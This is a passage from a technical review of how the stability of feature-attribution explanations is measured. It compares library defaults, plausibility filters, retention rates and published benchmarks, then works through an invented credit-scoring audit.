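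Captum's radius is in whatever units the model receives. In a loan table with raw units, age can change by about a week and income by 2 cents. Image models often receive pixel values divided by a standard deviation of about 0.23, which makes the radius 0.0046 of the full brightness range, or just over one step on the usual 256-level scale.

Quantus defaults to 200 draws and a noise bound of 0.2, ten times Captum's radius. Its documentation lists Gaussian noise as the default for max-sensitivity, but for average-sensitivity it lists uniform noise in one place and Gaussian noise in another. Quantus also lets the user choose a norm for the denominator but doesn't explain what that norm measures, so the user has to check the source code.

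Someone who copies an example may get different settings again. Quantus' *Getting Started* and Quantus' *Tutorial Getting Started.ipynb* both use ten draws, but the first sets the bound to 0.2 and the second to 0.1. The guide warns that evaluation metrics are often sensitive to their settings and recommends varying them.

*FRInGe* uses the name "Max Sensitivity" for a local stability ratio. It draws ten changes of up to 0.02 in each value and divides by the 2-norm of each change. It describes the result as a sampled approximation, not a worst-case bound. The attribench library adds uniform noise and lets the user choose the radius and number of draws. Its code scales each explanation so that the largest attribution has size 1.

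Suppose the original explanation of a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has length 4 and a largest attribution of 0.5. In the worst of ten draws, with noise of up to 0.02, it moves by 1 in the 2-norm, while its length and largest attribution stay the same. The same change then gets these scores:

| Calculation | Score |
|---|---|
| Max-sensitivity without rescaling | 1 |
| Yeh and colleagues' experiments | 0.25 |
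| Captum | 0.25 |
| attribench, using the 2-norm | 2 |
| *FRInGe* | 0.056 |

For images of one size, *FRInGe*'s divisor is almost constant, so it hardly affects which explainer ranks first. On the image classifier ResNet-18, the median score was 0.076 for the paper's own explainer and 0.083 for integrated gradients. Multiplying these scores by the typical divisor of 4.48 gives changes of about 0.34 and 0.37. But Inception-v3, another of the paper's classifiers, normally takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, for which the divisor is about 5.98, so an identical change in the explanation would get a score 25% lower than on ResNet-18. Integrated gradients had the lower median on four of the six classifiers, and the paper concludes that its own explainer has no general advantage in stability.

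Pereira and colleagues ran Quantus with 20 draws instead of 200. One of their max-sensitivity scores reached 72.6, which is hard to interpret without knowing the denominator. In some groups, LIME's mean average-sensitivity was higher than its mean max-sensitivity (0.374 against 0.344, for example), which is impossible if both scores use the same draws and formula. LIME generally had the lowest sensitivity of their three explainers. But among the cases that every model classified correctly, it also had the lowest average faithfulness at every level of model performance, so its stability is weak evidence in its favour.

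Scores are comparable only if the tests used the same cases, input scaling, region, number of draws, rescaling and divisor. The software version matters too, and the Quantus developers ask users to record it because the library is still changing. A tester who saves every changed input and its explanation can later calculate any of these scores for those draws without running the explainer again.

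## Keeping inputs plausible and predictions unchanged

A ball or a box limits only how far the attributes can move, so it may contain inputs that describe people who could not exist and inputs for which the model makes a different decision. Testers can filter out such inputs before calculating the score.

A filter can never raise the true max-sensitivity, because it shrinks the region, but it can raise or lower average-sensitivity. Suppose each of the toy model's four attributes moves up or down by exactly 0.1. If all 16 combinations are equally likely, explainer A's explanation moves by 0.3 on average and B's by 0.15. If the attributes are so strongly correlated that they can plausibly only all rise or all fall together, A's explanation still moves by 0.3, but B's now moves by 0.4. The filter therefore changes B from appearing half as sensitive as A to appearing a third more sensitive.

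### Impossible inputs and unusual ones

An input can be impossible, because it breaks a rule such as debt never being negative, or possible but unusual, because it combines values that rarely occur together. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured the two problems separately and found that fixing one may have no effect on the other.

One experiment added normally distributed noise to five numeric attributes of 250 people from Adult, a dataset of US census records, scaling the noise to each attribute's standard deviation. About 73% of the resulting records were impossible, mostly because capital gains or losses had become negative. Most people in the data have zero for both, and symmetric noise makes each zero negative half the time, so at least one of the two becomes negative in three out of four such records. Reducing the noise would not help, because even a tiny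 amount makes a zero negative just as often. Noise that followed the correlations in the data produced the same share of impossible records.

Noise that followed the correlations between attributes produced fewer unusual inputs. In a breast cancer dataset, the mean radius and mean perimeter of cell nuclei are almost perfectly correlated. Independent noise in these two attributes produced unusual combinations 66% of the time, compared with 12% for correlated noise. For radius and texture, which are weakly correlated, the rate was about 7% for both kinds of noise.

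A tester therefore needs a list of rules as well as a check against real data. Burger's check measures the distance from a changed input to its tenth-nearest real record and flags the input if that distance is larger than it is for 90% of real records. By design, the check also flags about one real person in ten. If the applicant is one of them, it may discard nearly all the changed inputs near hers, and the tester should report that instead of a score.

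If an explanation changes only at implausible inputs, the change usually matters little in practice. The model had no training data there, so its behaviour is largely accidental, and no applicant will receive the explanation. The exceptions are typing errors and fraud. If the bank's system accepts an age of 4 where the clerk meant 40, a test of data-entry errors has to include that input.

### Building neighbours from real records

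Instead of generating changes and discarding the bad ones, a tester can move the input towards real records. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, do this for tables in the following steps:

1. Group a validation set into clusters of about ten records. Represent each cluster by its medoid, the record with the smallest total distance to the others.
2. For each medoid, find the nearest other medoids, five by default.
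3. Assign the input to a cluster and pick one of the neighbours of that cluster's medoid at random.
4. Move each numeric attribute part of the way towards its value in the chosen medoid.
5. Replace each categorical attribute with the medoid's category, with a default probability of 5%.
6. Repeat this to get 100 changed inputs, and discard those for which the model predicts a different class.

For a numeric attribute with value $x_j$ in the input and $m_j$ in the medoid, the new value is

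$$\tilde{x}_j = (1 - a)\,x_j + a\,m_j,$$

where $a$ is a random fraction that averages 0.05 by default. If the applicant is 40 and earns 30,000 euros, and the medoid is 44 and earns 36,000, a fraction of 0.05 gives an age of 40.2 and an income of 30,300 euros.

A value between two non-negative numbers cannot be negative, so this method avoids the problem with capital gains. Rules that link attributes are harder to satisfy. Suppose nobody starts work before 16, the applicant is 40 with 24 years in work, and the medoid is 30 with 14 years. Moving both attributes 10% of the way to the medoid gives a plausible 39-year-old with 23 years in work. If the tester draws a separate fraction for each attribute, age could move 10% of the way and years in work 2%, which gives a 39-year-old who started work at 15. Replacing categories one at a time can also produce implausible combinations, such as a pensioner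 who lives on a salary.

### Results on eight datasets

Vascotto and colleagues explained neural networks with integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. The last two pass the network's output, or its difference from a reference output, backwards through the layers to the input. They combined the three explanations by ranking the attributes and, separately, by averaging the attributions. Their robustness score is the average Spearman correlation between the explanation of the original input and those of its neighbours. They state that the score lies between 0 and 1, but Spearman's correlation can be negative.

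They call an explanation robust if its own score and the score predicted from nearby validation cases are both at least 0.80. To check the scores, they trained three networks per dataset and assumed that the networks would agree more often on inputs with robust explanations. The last two columns below give the probability that an input on which the networks agree has a higher score than one on which they disagree, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each figure is for whichever way of combining explanations did better.

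| Dataset | Robust, combined by rank | Robust, combined by averaging | Agreement check, medoid neighbours | Agreement check, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beans | 74.6% | 93.0% | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Cancer | 62.0% | 100% | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Mushroom | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| White wine | 7.5% | 56.5% | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Adult | 63.4% | 72.6% | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Bank marketing | 65.2% | 44.6% | 0.67 | 0.66 |
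| HELOC | 62.8% | 60.6% | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Ocean | 79.1% | 53.5% | 0.52 | 0.44 |

Medoid neighbours did better than random noise on five of the seven datasets where the check was possible, but their lead on the bank data is negligible, and the cancer result depends on only four inputs on which the networks disagreed. Random noise did clearly better on Adult, one of the larger datasets.

The mushroom data casts doubt on the check. All three networks were always right and so always agreed, yet almost every explanation scored below 0.80. This may be partly because the changes were large. All 21 attributes are categorical, and each took the medoid's category with a probability of 15%, so a neighbour could differ from the original in about three attributes.

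Vascotto and colleagues also report that explanations were more robust among medoid neighbours than under random noise. This ordering is partly an assumption, because one property they require of a good robustness score is that plausible neighbourhoods score higher than implausible ones. They then present the higher scores as confirmation that their measure has this property. But an explainer can really be less stable among plausible inputs, as B is when the attributes rise and fall together. Under this requirement, that finding would count as a fault in the measure.

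The comparison also favours medoid neighbours because copying a category from a similar record often changes nothing, whereas random noise always switches to a different category. If the similar record has the same category 60% of the time, a 5% chance of copying gives only a 2% chance of change.

### Rare classes and several models

Random noise may be especially misleading for rare cases. In *Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets*, Vascotto, Blasone and colleagues (2025) predicted frost damage in Poland from eight weather variables, using records of which only 1% were frost events. Replacing medoid neighbours with random noise lowered the robustness of integrated gradients more for frost events than for ordinary days. With medoid neighbours, average robustness scores for frost events ranged from 0.77 for layer-wise relevance propagation to 0.98 for DeepLIFT.

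The size of the changes was chosen so that at least 95% of neighbours kept their predicted class. Because frost events are much rarer than ordinary days, a tester should check this separately for each class. If every neighbour of a frost event changed class and every neighbour of an ordinary day kept its class, the overall figure would still be about 99%.

Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond single-model XAI*, combined explanations from a neural network, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier. They kept a changed input only if all three models gave it the same class as before. On average, they kept 67% to 89% of the changed inputs, depending on the dataset. For one cancer case on which the models disagreed, they kept only two of 100, too few for a reliable average.

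They also compared explainers on the neural network alone. Across five datasets, average robustness was between 0.79 and 0.98 for DeepLIFT, 0.18 and 0.56 for LIME, and 0.09 and 0.36 for SHAP. LIME and SHAP were evidently unstable even with plausible neighbours, though some of their difference from DeepLIFT may come from random variation, which DeepLIFT does not have.

### Implausible inputs inside the explainer

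Even when the tester uses only plausible inputs, LIME may make implausible altered copies of them. Burger compared LIME's own sampling with a version that drew complete records from each input's real neighbours. The comparison used 250 people from the Adult dataset, six attributes and a random forest.

| How LIME got its samples | Top attribute differs from the reference | Samples flagged as unusual |
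|---|---|---|
| Real neighbours, drawn again | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| Real neighbours, with every attribute shuffled | 20.4% | 4.8% |
| LIME's own sampling | 90.0% | 35.9% |

Only 0.2% of LIME's own samples were impossible, far fewer than in the experiment with five numeric attributes, which included capital gains and losses. But more than a third were unusual, compared with 10% of the real records Burger had set aside. LIME's linear model also fitted the random forest worse on real neighbours than on LIME's own samples, with a mean squared error of 0.017 instead of 0.006.

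This does not prove that the unusual samples caused the different explanations, because LIME's own sampling also spreads much further from the input. The shuffled version isolates the effect of broken correlations better. It changed the top attribute more often than a fresh draw did, yet the fit was almost the same. Two LIME explanations can therefore fit the model almost equally well but rank different attributes first. A tester who finds LIME unstable should try it with samples from real neighbours before attributing the instability to the model.

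### Discarding changes that alter the prediction

The other common filter keeps only input changes that leave the prediction the same. If a photograph's predicted class changes from cat to dog, the two explanations are for different predictions, so they should differ. Counting that difference as instability would penalise an explainer for correct behaviour.

This argument is weaker for a credit model with a single score. The explanation describes the default probability whether or not the bank approves the loan, so explanations for inputs on opposite sides of the approval limit are still comparable. A class filter can also discard the wrong inputs. With a limit of 50%, it discards an input whose default probability rises from 49% to 51%, because the class changes, but keeps one whose probability rises from 51% to 99%. Limiting how much the score may change handles both cases better. If the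 model has several classes, the tester can also explain the original class's score for both inputs.

Whichever rule testers choose, they should report the retention rate, the share of changed inputs that pass. Suppose one model keeps its prediction for 90 of 100 changes and another for only 20. The second model's score covers only the 20 changes that disturbed it least, so that model may look more stable for that reason alone. A fairer comparison uses only the changes that pass for both models.

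Choosing the size of the changes to reach a target retention rate gives more fragile models gentler tests, a problem similar to the one with boxes built to keep the prediction. In Vascotto and colleagues' experiments, the random noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 on Adult but only 0.001 on the ocean data, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

### The same prediction for different reasons

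A model's reasoning can change even when its prediction doesn't. The decision tree in *ExSum* sends the values 2.99 and 3.01 of its second attribute down different branches, but both branches can lead to the same class. Suppose that attribute is debt. Below 3, the tree rejects applicants with low incomes, and above 3, it rejects those with too few years in their job. Someone with a low income and a new job is rejected either way, but for different reasons.

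The filter keeps this pair, and the test reports the change in explanation as instability. A tolerance on the score would not exclude the pair if both branches end in the same default probability. The change in explanation is correct, but it matters to the applicant. If she raises her income and her debt then rises slightly, the higher income no longer helps.

The tester should therefore report both the change and its source. Comparing the two paths is enough to find the source for a tree, while comparing hidden layers gives a rough indication for a neural network. *ExSum* adds that slowly varying explanations are easier to understand whether or not they are correct, so stability is useful but should not be confused with accuracy.

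### A stricter definition of similar inputs

Kiourti and colleagues, who require similar inputs to have similar outputs, define the inputs similar to $x$ as

$$\big\{x' : |F_y(x) - F_y(x')| \le \delta,\ \ \|x' - x\|_2 \le \rho\big\},$$

where $F_y$ is the logit of the class $y$ that the model predicts for $x$. Their score is the average 2-norm change in the explanation over this set.

To find such inputs, they train a generative adversarial network for each image. One network generates images, and a second learns to distinguish them from copies of the original. Extra terms in the training objective control the logit and keep the predicted class the same. Training takes about 46 seconds for a small colour photograph and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

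In the experiments, $\delta$ is 5, which is generous. In a two-class model, if the other logit stays the same, a logit drop of 5 lowers a probability of 99.9% to 87%. The printed objective also conflicts with the definition. It penalises the generator only when the logit has fallen by less than $\delta$, so it pushes images away from the original score.

Kiourti and colleagues trained an accurate and an inaccurate model on each of three image datasets. Their score ranked the explainers in the same order for both models on every dataset, while existing measures did not. Under the sensitivity measure of Bhatt and colleagues, for example, integrated gradients ranked last on the accurate CIFAR-10 model and fourth on the inaccurate one. Kiourti and colleagues take the consistent ranking as evidence that their score measures the explainer alone.

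That conclusion needs more support. The formula does not rescale the attributions, so an explainer could rank first on every model just because its attributions are always small. It is also unclear whether the ranking should stay the same across models, since an explainer may suit one model better than another. The definition is still useful, and a tester can apply it without the generator by drawing ordinary changes and discarding those that move the score too far.

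### Rotated and shifted images

Some changes that people barely notice are large under the usual distance metrics. Suppose a black image contains a white vertical line, one pixel wide and 20 pixels long. If the line moves one pixel to the right, 40 pixels change by the full brightness range. The 2-norm distance is 6.3, and any max-norm ball around the original that contains the shifted image also contains every other possible image.

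The solution is to measure the change by its own parameter. If $T_\theta$ rotates an image by the angle $\theta$, the region can be all rotations of up to 15 degrees:

$$R(x) = \{T_\theta(x) : |\theta| \le 15^\circ\}.$$

This region has only one dimension, so a tester can check it thoroughly by trying every degree of rotation. Combining rotation with shifts and brightness changes gives a small hyperbox of parameters.

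The explanation should rotate with the image. The tester therefore has to rotate the second heat map back before comparing it with the first:

$$D\big(T_\theta^{-1} E(f, T_\theta(x)),\; E(f, x)\big).$$

Without this step, a perfect explanation looks unstable. Rotating an image by 15 degrees moves a point that is 100 pixels from the centre by about 26 pixels, so the most important pixels of the two maps may not overlap.

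### The FASS benchmark

In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) applied five such changes to each image and compared explanations only if the most likely class stayed the same. Their benchmark, FASS, covers about 70,000 images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and COCO, a set of everyday scenes. They tested four image classifiers and four explainers.

| Change | Average retention | Highest retention |
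|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 15 degrees | 30.9% | 88.1% |
| Shift by 20 pixels | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Brightness multiplied by 1.5 | 0.8% | 9.0% |
| Random noise | 34.5% | 94.4% |
| Strong JPEG compression | 1.0% | 11.7% |

The FASS score is the average of structural similarity, rank correlation and the overlap of the top 100 values. Grad-CAM, which builds a heat map from the network's last layers, scored highest on every dataset, and LIME scored lowest. On ImageNet, the scores were 0.72 for Grad-CAM, 0.46 for integrated gradients, 0.43 for GradientSHAP (a gradient-based approximation of SHAP) and 0.33 for LIME. Grad-CAM's lead is partly due to its low resolution. For some of the networks, its map has only 7 by 7 cells before enlargement, which smooths over small differences.

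FASS rescales rank correlations so that two unrelated maps score 0.5 instead of 0. The listed figures appear to be the rescaled ones, because the published totals match the formula only if they are. The 0.60 for integrated gradients on ImageNet would then be a correlation of about 0.21, and LIME's 0.58 would be about 0.16. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar say LIME preserves the ranking of importance comparatively well, but a correlation of 0.16 is close to zero.

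The average FASS score was 0.50 for rotations and shifts and 0.56 for brightness and noise. Almost no shifted or brightened images passed the filter, so the scores mainly compare rotation with noise, as Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar acknowledge. They conclude that benchmarks based only on noise overestimate stability. However, they don't mention rotating the heat maps back, so the gap may reflect the rotation itself. They also tested each change at only one strength, and stronger noise might have reversed the order. The rotated images that passed the filter may also have come from different originals than the noisy ones that passed.

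The retention figures also have problems. For COCO, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar replaced the final layer of each classifier with one for 80 classes but did not train the models on COCO. For CIFAR-10, they kept the 1,000 ImageNet classes and enlarged the tiny images sevenfold. Predictions from such models can easily change for no good reason.

The figures are also inconsistent. Average retention was 63.3% on ImageNet, 28.9% on COCO and 11.5% on CIFAR-10, which gives a mean of 34.6%. The averages by type of change give a mean of 13.5%, although both sets should summarise the same experiments. Even if every type of change had reached its highest retention on ImageNet, the ImageNet average would be 40.8%, well below the reported 63.3%. The smallest group of retained pairs reportedly had 553 members, but 0.6% of ImageNet's 40,000 images is 240. Until someone resolves these inconsistencies,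 the benchmark is better evidence that studies should report retention rates than it is for any particular rate.

### Reworded text

Text has no natural measure of a small change, because replacing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while rewriting the whole sentence may leave its meaning intact. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses changes that occur in real documents. It applies typing errors, deleted words, shuffled words, synonyms and back-translation (into German and back into English) to 200 texts from each of three datasets. Its explainer removes one word at a time and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls. The paper then counts how often the changes to the text alter which word is most important.

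| Change | BERT and RoBERTa | Qwen and Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted words | 83% | 20% |
| Shuffled words | 69% | 22% |
| Synonyms or back-translation | 3% | 2% |

BERT and RoBERTa are small text classifiers, while the Qwen and Llama language models have at least 50 times as many parameters. Filtering on the predicted class lowered the overall rate only slightly, from 47.5% to 47.1% for BERT and from 14.7% to 12.5% for the smaller Qwen model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the larger models give much more stable explanations and recommend them where regulators require consistency.

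This conclusion is unsafe because the measure's formula, as printed, compares the position of the most important word rather than the word itself. Suppose that word is the eleventh of 20 words, and the tester deletes four at random. Its position stays the same only if all four come after it, which happens 2.6% of the time. A perfectly stable explanation would therefore count as changed in 97% of cases.

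If Zhang and colleagues did compare positions, the low rates for the larger models must have another cause. One possible cause is the tie-breaking rule, which picks the leftmost word. If a model is so confident that removing any single word leaves its probability the same, all the words tie and the rule picks the first word both before and after the change, so the explanation would look stable even though it contains no information.

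RoBERTa's results are also suspicious because its predicted label stayed the same in effectively all 10,800 changed texts, even those that had lost a fifth of their words. A classifier that gives every text the same label would produce the same result, and the study doesn't report RoBERTa's accuracy on these datasets. A tester can avoid these problems by matching words between the two versions, counting deleted top words separately, and checking that the classifier works.

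In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced words with synonyms and found that their stability score for SHAP fell slightly. But the score compares different sentences with the same label, such as two unrelated positive film reviews. Because it does not compare a sentence with its reworded version, it cannot show whether rewording changed any explanation.

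Word-based explainers also create implausible inputs when they remove or mask words. *ExSum* gives the example of a film-review classifier explained with SHAP, where common words such as "the" and "of" tended to get positive attributions because masking them made the sentences ungrammatical, and the classifier rated ungrammatical sentences more negatively. The attributions were correct for the masked sentences but would mislead someone who wanted to know which words expressed the reviewer's opinion.

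*LIME-LLM* (2026) addresses this by having a language model fill the gaps, producing one new text for each pattern of masked words. It avoids free paraphrasing, which can change grammar, vocabulary and tone at once, making it impossible to tell which change mattered. But if the language model replaces "terrible" with "awful", the prediction will hardly change, and the most important word in the review will look irrelevant.

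## From audit question to reported result: a worked credit-scoring test

Subhash and colleagues leave the choice of perturbation region to the application, so an auditor has to start with a question and find the region that fits it. Most audits of a credit model ask one of these questions:

| Question | Region | Why it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do ordinary measurement errors change the explanation? | 2-norm ball, with each attribute divided by its typical error | Independent errors of equal size have no preferred direction | The errors share a cause, such as a wrong exchange rate, so they do have a preferred direction |
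| What is the largest change that anyone could cause within stated limits? | Cube (max-norm ball), searched with an optimiser | Every attribute can reach its limit at once | The worst corner describes an applicant who could not exist |
| Does the model use a protected attribute directly? | Segment: flip that attribute and nothing else | Nothing else can have caused a change | Other attributes stand in for the protected one |
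| Do people who are alike in one respect get similar explanations? | Cylinder, with stated limits on the free attributes | Only the shared attribute has to match | The limits on the free attributes decide the result |
| Do realistic combinations of changes alter the explanation? | Hyperbox, usually with a filter | Each attribute has its own limits | One attribute dominates the result |

*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), which uses nearly 400,000 loans from the US lender Lending Club, warns that unconstrained changes to credit data easily produce unrealistic applicants and so confuse claims about robustness.

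### An invented credit model

Suppose a bank gives each applicant the score

$$f = z_1 - z_2 + 0.5\,z_1z_2 + 0.8\,s\,z_1,$$

where higher is better. Income $z_1$ and debt $z_2$ are in standard deviations from the average, and the flag $s$ is 1 for members of a protected group and 0 for everyone else. The average income is 30,000 euros with a standard deviation of 10,000, and the average debt is 10,000 euros with a standard deviation of 5,000. The applicant has average income and debt and is not in the group, so all three attributes are zero, and so is her score.

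The explanation is the gradient in income and debt:

$$E = (1 + 0.5z_2 + 0.8s,\;\; -1 + 0.5z_1).$$

For this applicant it is $(1, -1)$, which has length 1.41. If her attributes change to $z_1$, $z_2$ and $s$, the explanation moves by

$$\sqrt{(0.5z_2 + 0.8s)^2 + (0.5z_1)^2}.$$

When $s$ stays at 0, this is half the straight-line distance between the old and new inputs, so the tests that don't change the flag differ only in how far their regions extend.

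| Test | Largest explanation change | Share of original length | An input that produces it | Score there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball of radius 0.2 | 0.10 | 7% | income +0.2 | 0.20 |
| Cube of half-width 0.2 | 0.14 | 10% | income +0.2, debt +0.2 | 0.02 |
| Flag flipped | 0.80 | 57% | $s = 1$ | 0 |
| Income within 0.2, debt from −3 to 3 | 1.50 | 106% | income +0.2, debt +3 | −2.50 |
| Income ±0.5, debt ±0.1, either flag | 0.89 | 63% | income +0.5, debt +0.1, $s = 1$ | 0.83 |
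| The same box, score within 0.3 | 0.86 | 61% | income +0.22, debt +0.1, $s = 1$ | 0.30 |

The same explanation of the same prediction can therefore look very stable or very unstable. These figures measure different things, and none of them is wrong.

### Measurement noise and the worst case

Every point on the edge of the ball is 0.2 away from the applicant, so the explanation changes by 0.10 there. The radius allows an error of €2,000 in income, €1,000 in debt, or smaller errors in both. Whether the radius is large enough depends on how accurate the bank's records are. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each attribute, the ball contains the combined error 86% of the time. A radius of 0.245 would contain it 95% of the time and raise the maximum change to 0.12. On average, these errors change the explanation by 0.06. An auditor may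 conclude that ordinary errors barely affect how strongly income and debt count for this applicant.

In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) trained a model on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. When they changed its inputs with a "strength" of 0.01, the predicted default probability moved by 0.078 on average and by 0.33 at most. They describe the input change as 1% but don't say 1% of what, and they measured the change in the prediction rather than in the explanation. In the invented model, changes within the ball move the score by up to 0.29 but the explanation by only 0.10.

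The corners of the cube are $0.2\sqrt{2} = 0.283$ from its center, and the explanation changes by 0.14 there. Running the explainer once at each of the four corners is enough to find this change, while ten random draws typically find only about 0.12. An auditor may conclude that no correction of up to 2,000 euros in income and 1,000 euros in debt can change this applicant's explanation by more than 0.14.

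At the corner where both attributes rise by 0.2, the score rises by only 0.02, but at the corner where income falls and debt rises by the same amount, it falls by 0.42. Someone who wanted to change the explanation without affecting the decision would use the first corner. A filter that allowed the score to move by up to 0.3 would discard the second corner but keep the first, so the result would still be 0.14.

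### Flipping the group flag

Changing $s$ from 0 to 1 raises the income attribution from 1 to 1.8, so the explanation changes by 0.80. The score stays at 0 because the flag affects it only through income, and this applicant's income is exactly average. An auditor who compared only the scores would therefore miss the change in the explanation.

This result alone shows that the model uses the flag directly. The applicant's score would rise by 0.5 if she earned 5,000 euros more, and by 0.9 if she belonged to the group.

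The flip raises the score by 0.8 at an income one standard deviation above average and lowers it by 0.8 at one standard deviation below. The result at a single income therefore can't establish whether the model favours the group, and the auditor has to repeat the flip at other incomes before saying who benefits. Even if the flip had changed nothing, income or debt could still have acted as a proxy for the group.

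### Applicants with similar incomes

The cylinder contains everyone whose income is within 2,000 euros of the applicant's, with debt anywhere from −3 to 3 and the flag fixed at 0. Its furthest points are 3.007 away, so the result is 1.50. Nearly all of the change comes from debt, so limits of −2 and 2 would give 1.00.

Part of this region is impossible, because zero debt is −2 on the standardised scale and anything lower is a negative debt. Below −2 the income attribution also turns negative, as if earning more lowered the score. If the auditor adds a rule that debt cannot be negative, these reversals disappear. The maximum stays at 1.50, because an applicant can easily owe 25,000 euros, which is 3 on the standardised scale.

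An auditor may conclude that the bank should not give everyone who earns 30,000 euros the same advice, because extra income counts 2.5 times as much for someone who owes 25,000 euros as for this applicant. But this pair is extreme. If debt is roughly normally distributed and unrelated to income, the average difference from this applicant is about 0.4.

Pratama and Tseng found a similar pattern among 100 applicants, where the attribution for income took its more common sign only 53% of the time. They explain part of this by a legitimate interaction, in which income raises the predicted risk when the loan is large and lowers it otherwise. The 53% figure compares applicants across the whole dataset, so it does not show that any one applicant's explanation is unstable.

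They also sorted the applicants into five groups and found that the attributions within a group had an average coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 1.15. They conclude that similar applicants receive materially different explanations. That may be true, but five groups are a loose definition of "similar". The coefficient is also a poor measure if it was computed from signed attributions, because positive and negative values can cancel and bring the mean close to zero. Attributions of 0.10 and 0.08 have a coefficient of 0.11, while 0.10 and −0.08 have a coefficient of 9.

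### Joint changes, with and without a filter

The box lets income move by 5,000 euros and debt by 500 euros in either direction, and allows both values of the flag. The worst case has $s = 1$, debt at its upper limit and income at either limit. The first attribution then changes by $0.8 + 0.05 = 0.85$ and the second by 0.25, which gives a Euclidean distance of 0.89.

With the flag fixed at 0, the same box gives only 0.25. Most of the 0.89 therefore comes from changing the flag, which a correction to a form would rarely involve, so an auditor should report both figures. If every input in the box is equally likely, the explanation moves by 0.47 on average, but this average is also misleading because hardly any input moves it by about that much. The average is 0.13 when the flag is 0 and 0.81 when it is 1.

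At the worst input, the score has risen by 0.83, which could well change the bank's decision. The auditor may therefore want to compare only inputs with similar outputs, as Kiourti and colleagues propose. Suppose the score may move by at most 0.3. With $s = 1$ and debt at 0.1, the score is $1.85z_1 - 0.1$, so income can rise by no more than $0.4/1.85 = 0.216$. The second attribution then changes by 0.108, and the result is

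$$\sqrt{0.85^2 + 0.108^2} = 0.86.$$

Other debts do not give a larger result. At the lower debt limit, for example, income can fall by 0.229, but the first attribution changes by only 0.75, so the result is 0.76.

The filter hardly lowers the result because the flag can change the explanation without changing the score. Even when the filter allows no change in the score, the maximum is 0.85. An auditor may conclude that two applicants with the same score and nearly the same finances can get very different explanations, and that the flag is the main cause.

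The filter also makes the search harder. Without it, the tester need only check the eight corners of the box, but each corner moves the score by more than 0.3, so the filter rejects all eight. A tester who checked only the corners would have no inputs left, and software that reported this as zero sensitivity would be badly wrong. The true maximum lies where the change in score reaches 0.3, so the tester needs an optimiser that can handle the constraint, or many random draws. The filter keeps 60% of uniform draws with the flag at 0 and 33% of those with the flag at 1.

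### How the explanation distance changes the results

These figures leave out the flag's own attribution. If the auditor treats the flag as a number, its gradient is $0.8z_1$. Including this gradient raises the result for the ball from 0.10 to 0.19 and the result for the unfiltered box from 0.89 to 0.97. The result for the flip stays at 0.80 because the applicant's income is average ($z_1 = 0$), which makes the flag's gradient zero before and after the flip.

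Rescaling both explanations to length 1 lowers the ball's result to 0.07 and the flip's to 0.28, so the flip looks four times as serious as measurement noise instead of eight times. Subhash and colleagues describe a different rescaling, which divides the attributions by their sum so that they add up to 1. This is impossible here because the attributions 1 and −1 add up to zero.

A rank-based measure would give yet another result, reporting severe instability even though the attributions hardly change. Income and debt have attributions of equal size, so almost any change in the inputs breaks the tie. Income ranks first if both rise together, and debt ranks first if both fall together. Half of all changes within the ball put income first, however small the radius. The bank could avoid the problem by telling the applicant that income and debt matter equally.

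### What to report

A reader can repeat the filtered box test only if the auditor states all of the following:

| Item | Entry for this test |
|---|---|
| Distance between inputs | None; each attribute has its own limits |
| Scaling | Standard deviations in the bank's data: 10,000 euros for income, 5,000 for debt |
| Region | Hyperbox over income, debt and the group flag |
| Size | Income ±0.5, debt ±0.1, flag 0 or 1 |
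| Search | Exact calculation |
| Filter | Score within 0.3 of the original |
| Share of inputs kept | 60% with flag 0, 33% with flag 1, for uniform draws |
| Explanation distance | 2-norm of the change in the income and debt attributions, without rescaling |

The result is then 0.86, for an original explanation of length 1.41.

Existing guidance covers only part of this list. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, sorts the measures from 362 publications into 41 groups. One group tests whether similar inputs get similar explanations, and another tests whether an attacker can manipulate the explanation. The review treats the method of changing the input, the rescaling of explanations and the similarity measure as interchangeable parts, and warns that the first can significantly affect the results. It recommends using several complementary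 measures, trying different reasonable settings and comparing the results with those of naive or random explanations, since few measures have a clear threshold for a good score. This advice is useful for planning a test, but it does not specify which settings to publish or mention the share of inputs kept.

The comparison with a naive explanation needs care because an explainer that always returns $(1, -1)$ gets a perfect score in every test above. Dembinsky and colleagues describe a reverse attack that would expose this explainer. The attacker looks for an input that changes the prediction but leaves the explanation similar. This always works against a constant explanation, but it also works against the gradient of a linear model, which is correctly the same everywhere.

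One of the ten items on the checklist at the end of Sarpong and Commey's survey is a better safeguard. It is a check such as replacing the model's learned weights with random ones, after which the explanation should change substantially. The constant explanation fails this check, while the gradient of a linear model passes. The checklist also calls for at least one measure of faithfulness, at least one of stability, and, if the explainer uses sampling, the number of samples and the random seeds.

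It also covers which output the explanation describes, which the eight items above leave out. If the bank's score is the logarithm of the odds of repayment but the explanation describes the probability, the applicant's gradient is a quarter as long. Flipping the flag changes that gradient by 0.20 instead of 0.80.

However, the checklist does not include the norm, region, search or filter of the stability test. Sarpong and Commey's own examples show why it should. Their credit-risk example reports infidelity but no stability measure. Their image example reports a max-sensitivity of 0.18 at a radius of 0.02 without naming the norm. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a 2-norm ball would need a radius 388 times as large to contain the max-norm ball of radius 0.02. The score of 0.18 could therefore come from a very gentle test or a much harsher one.

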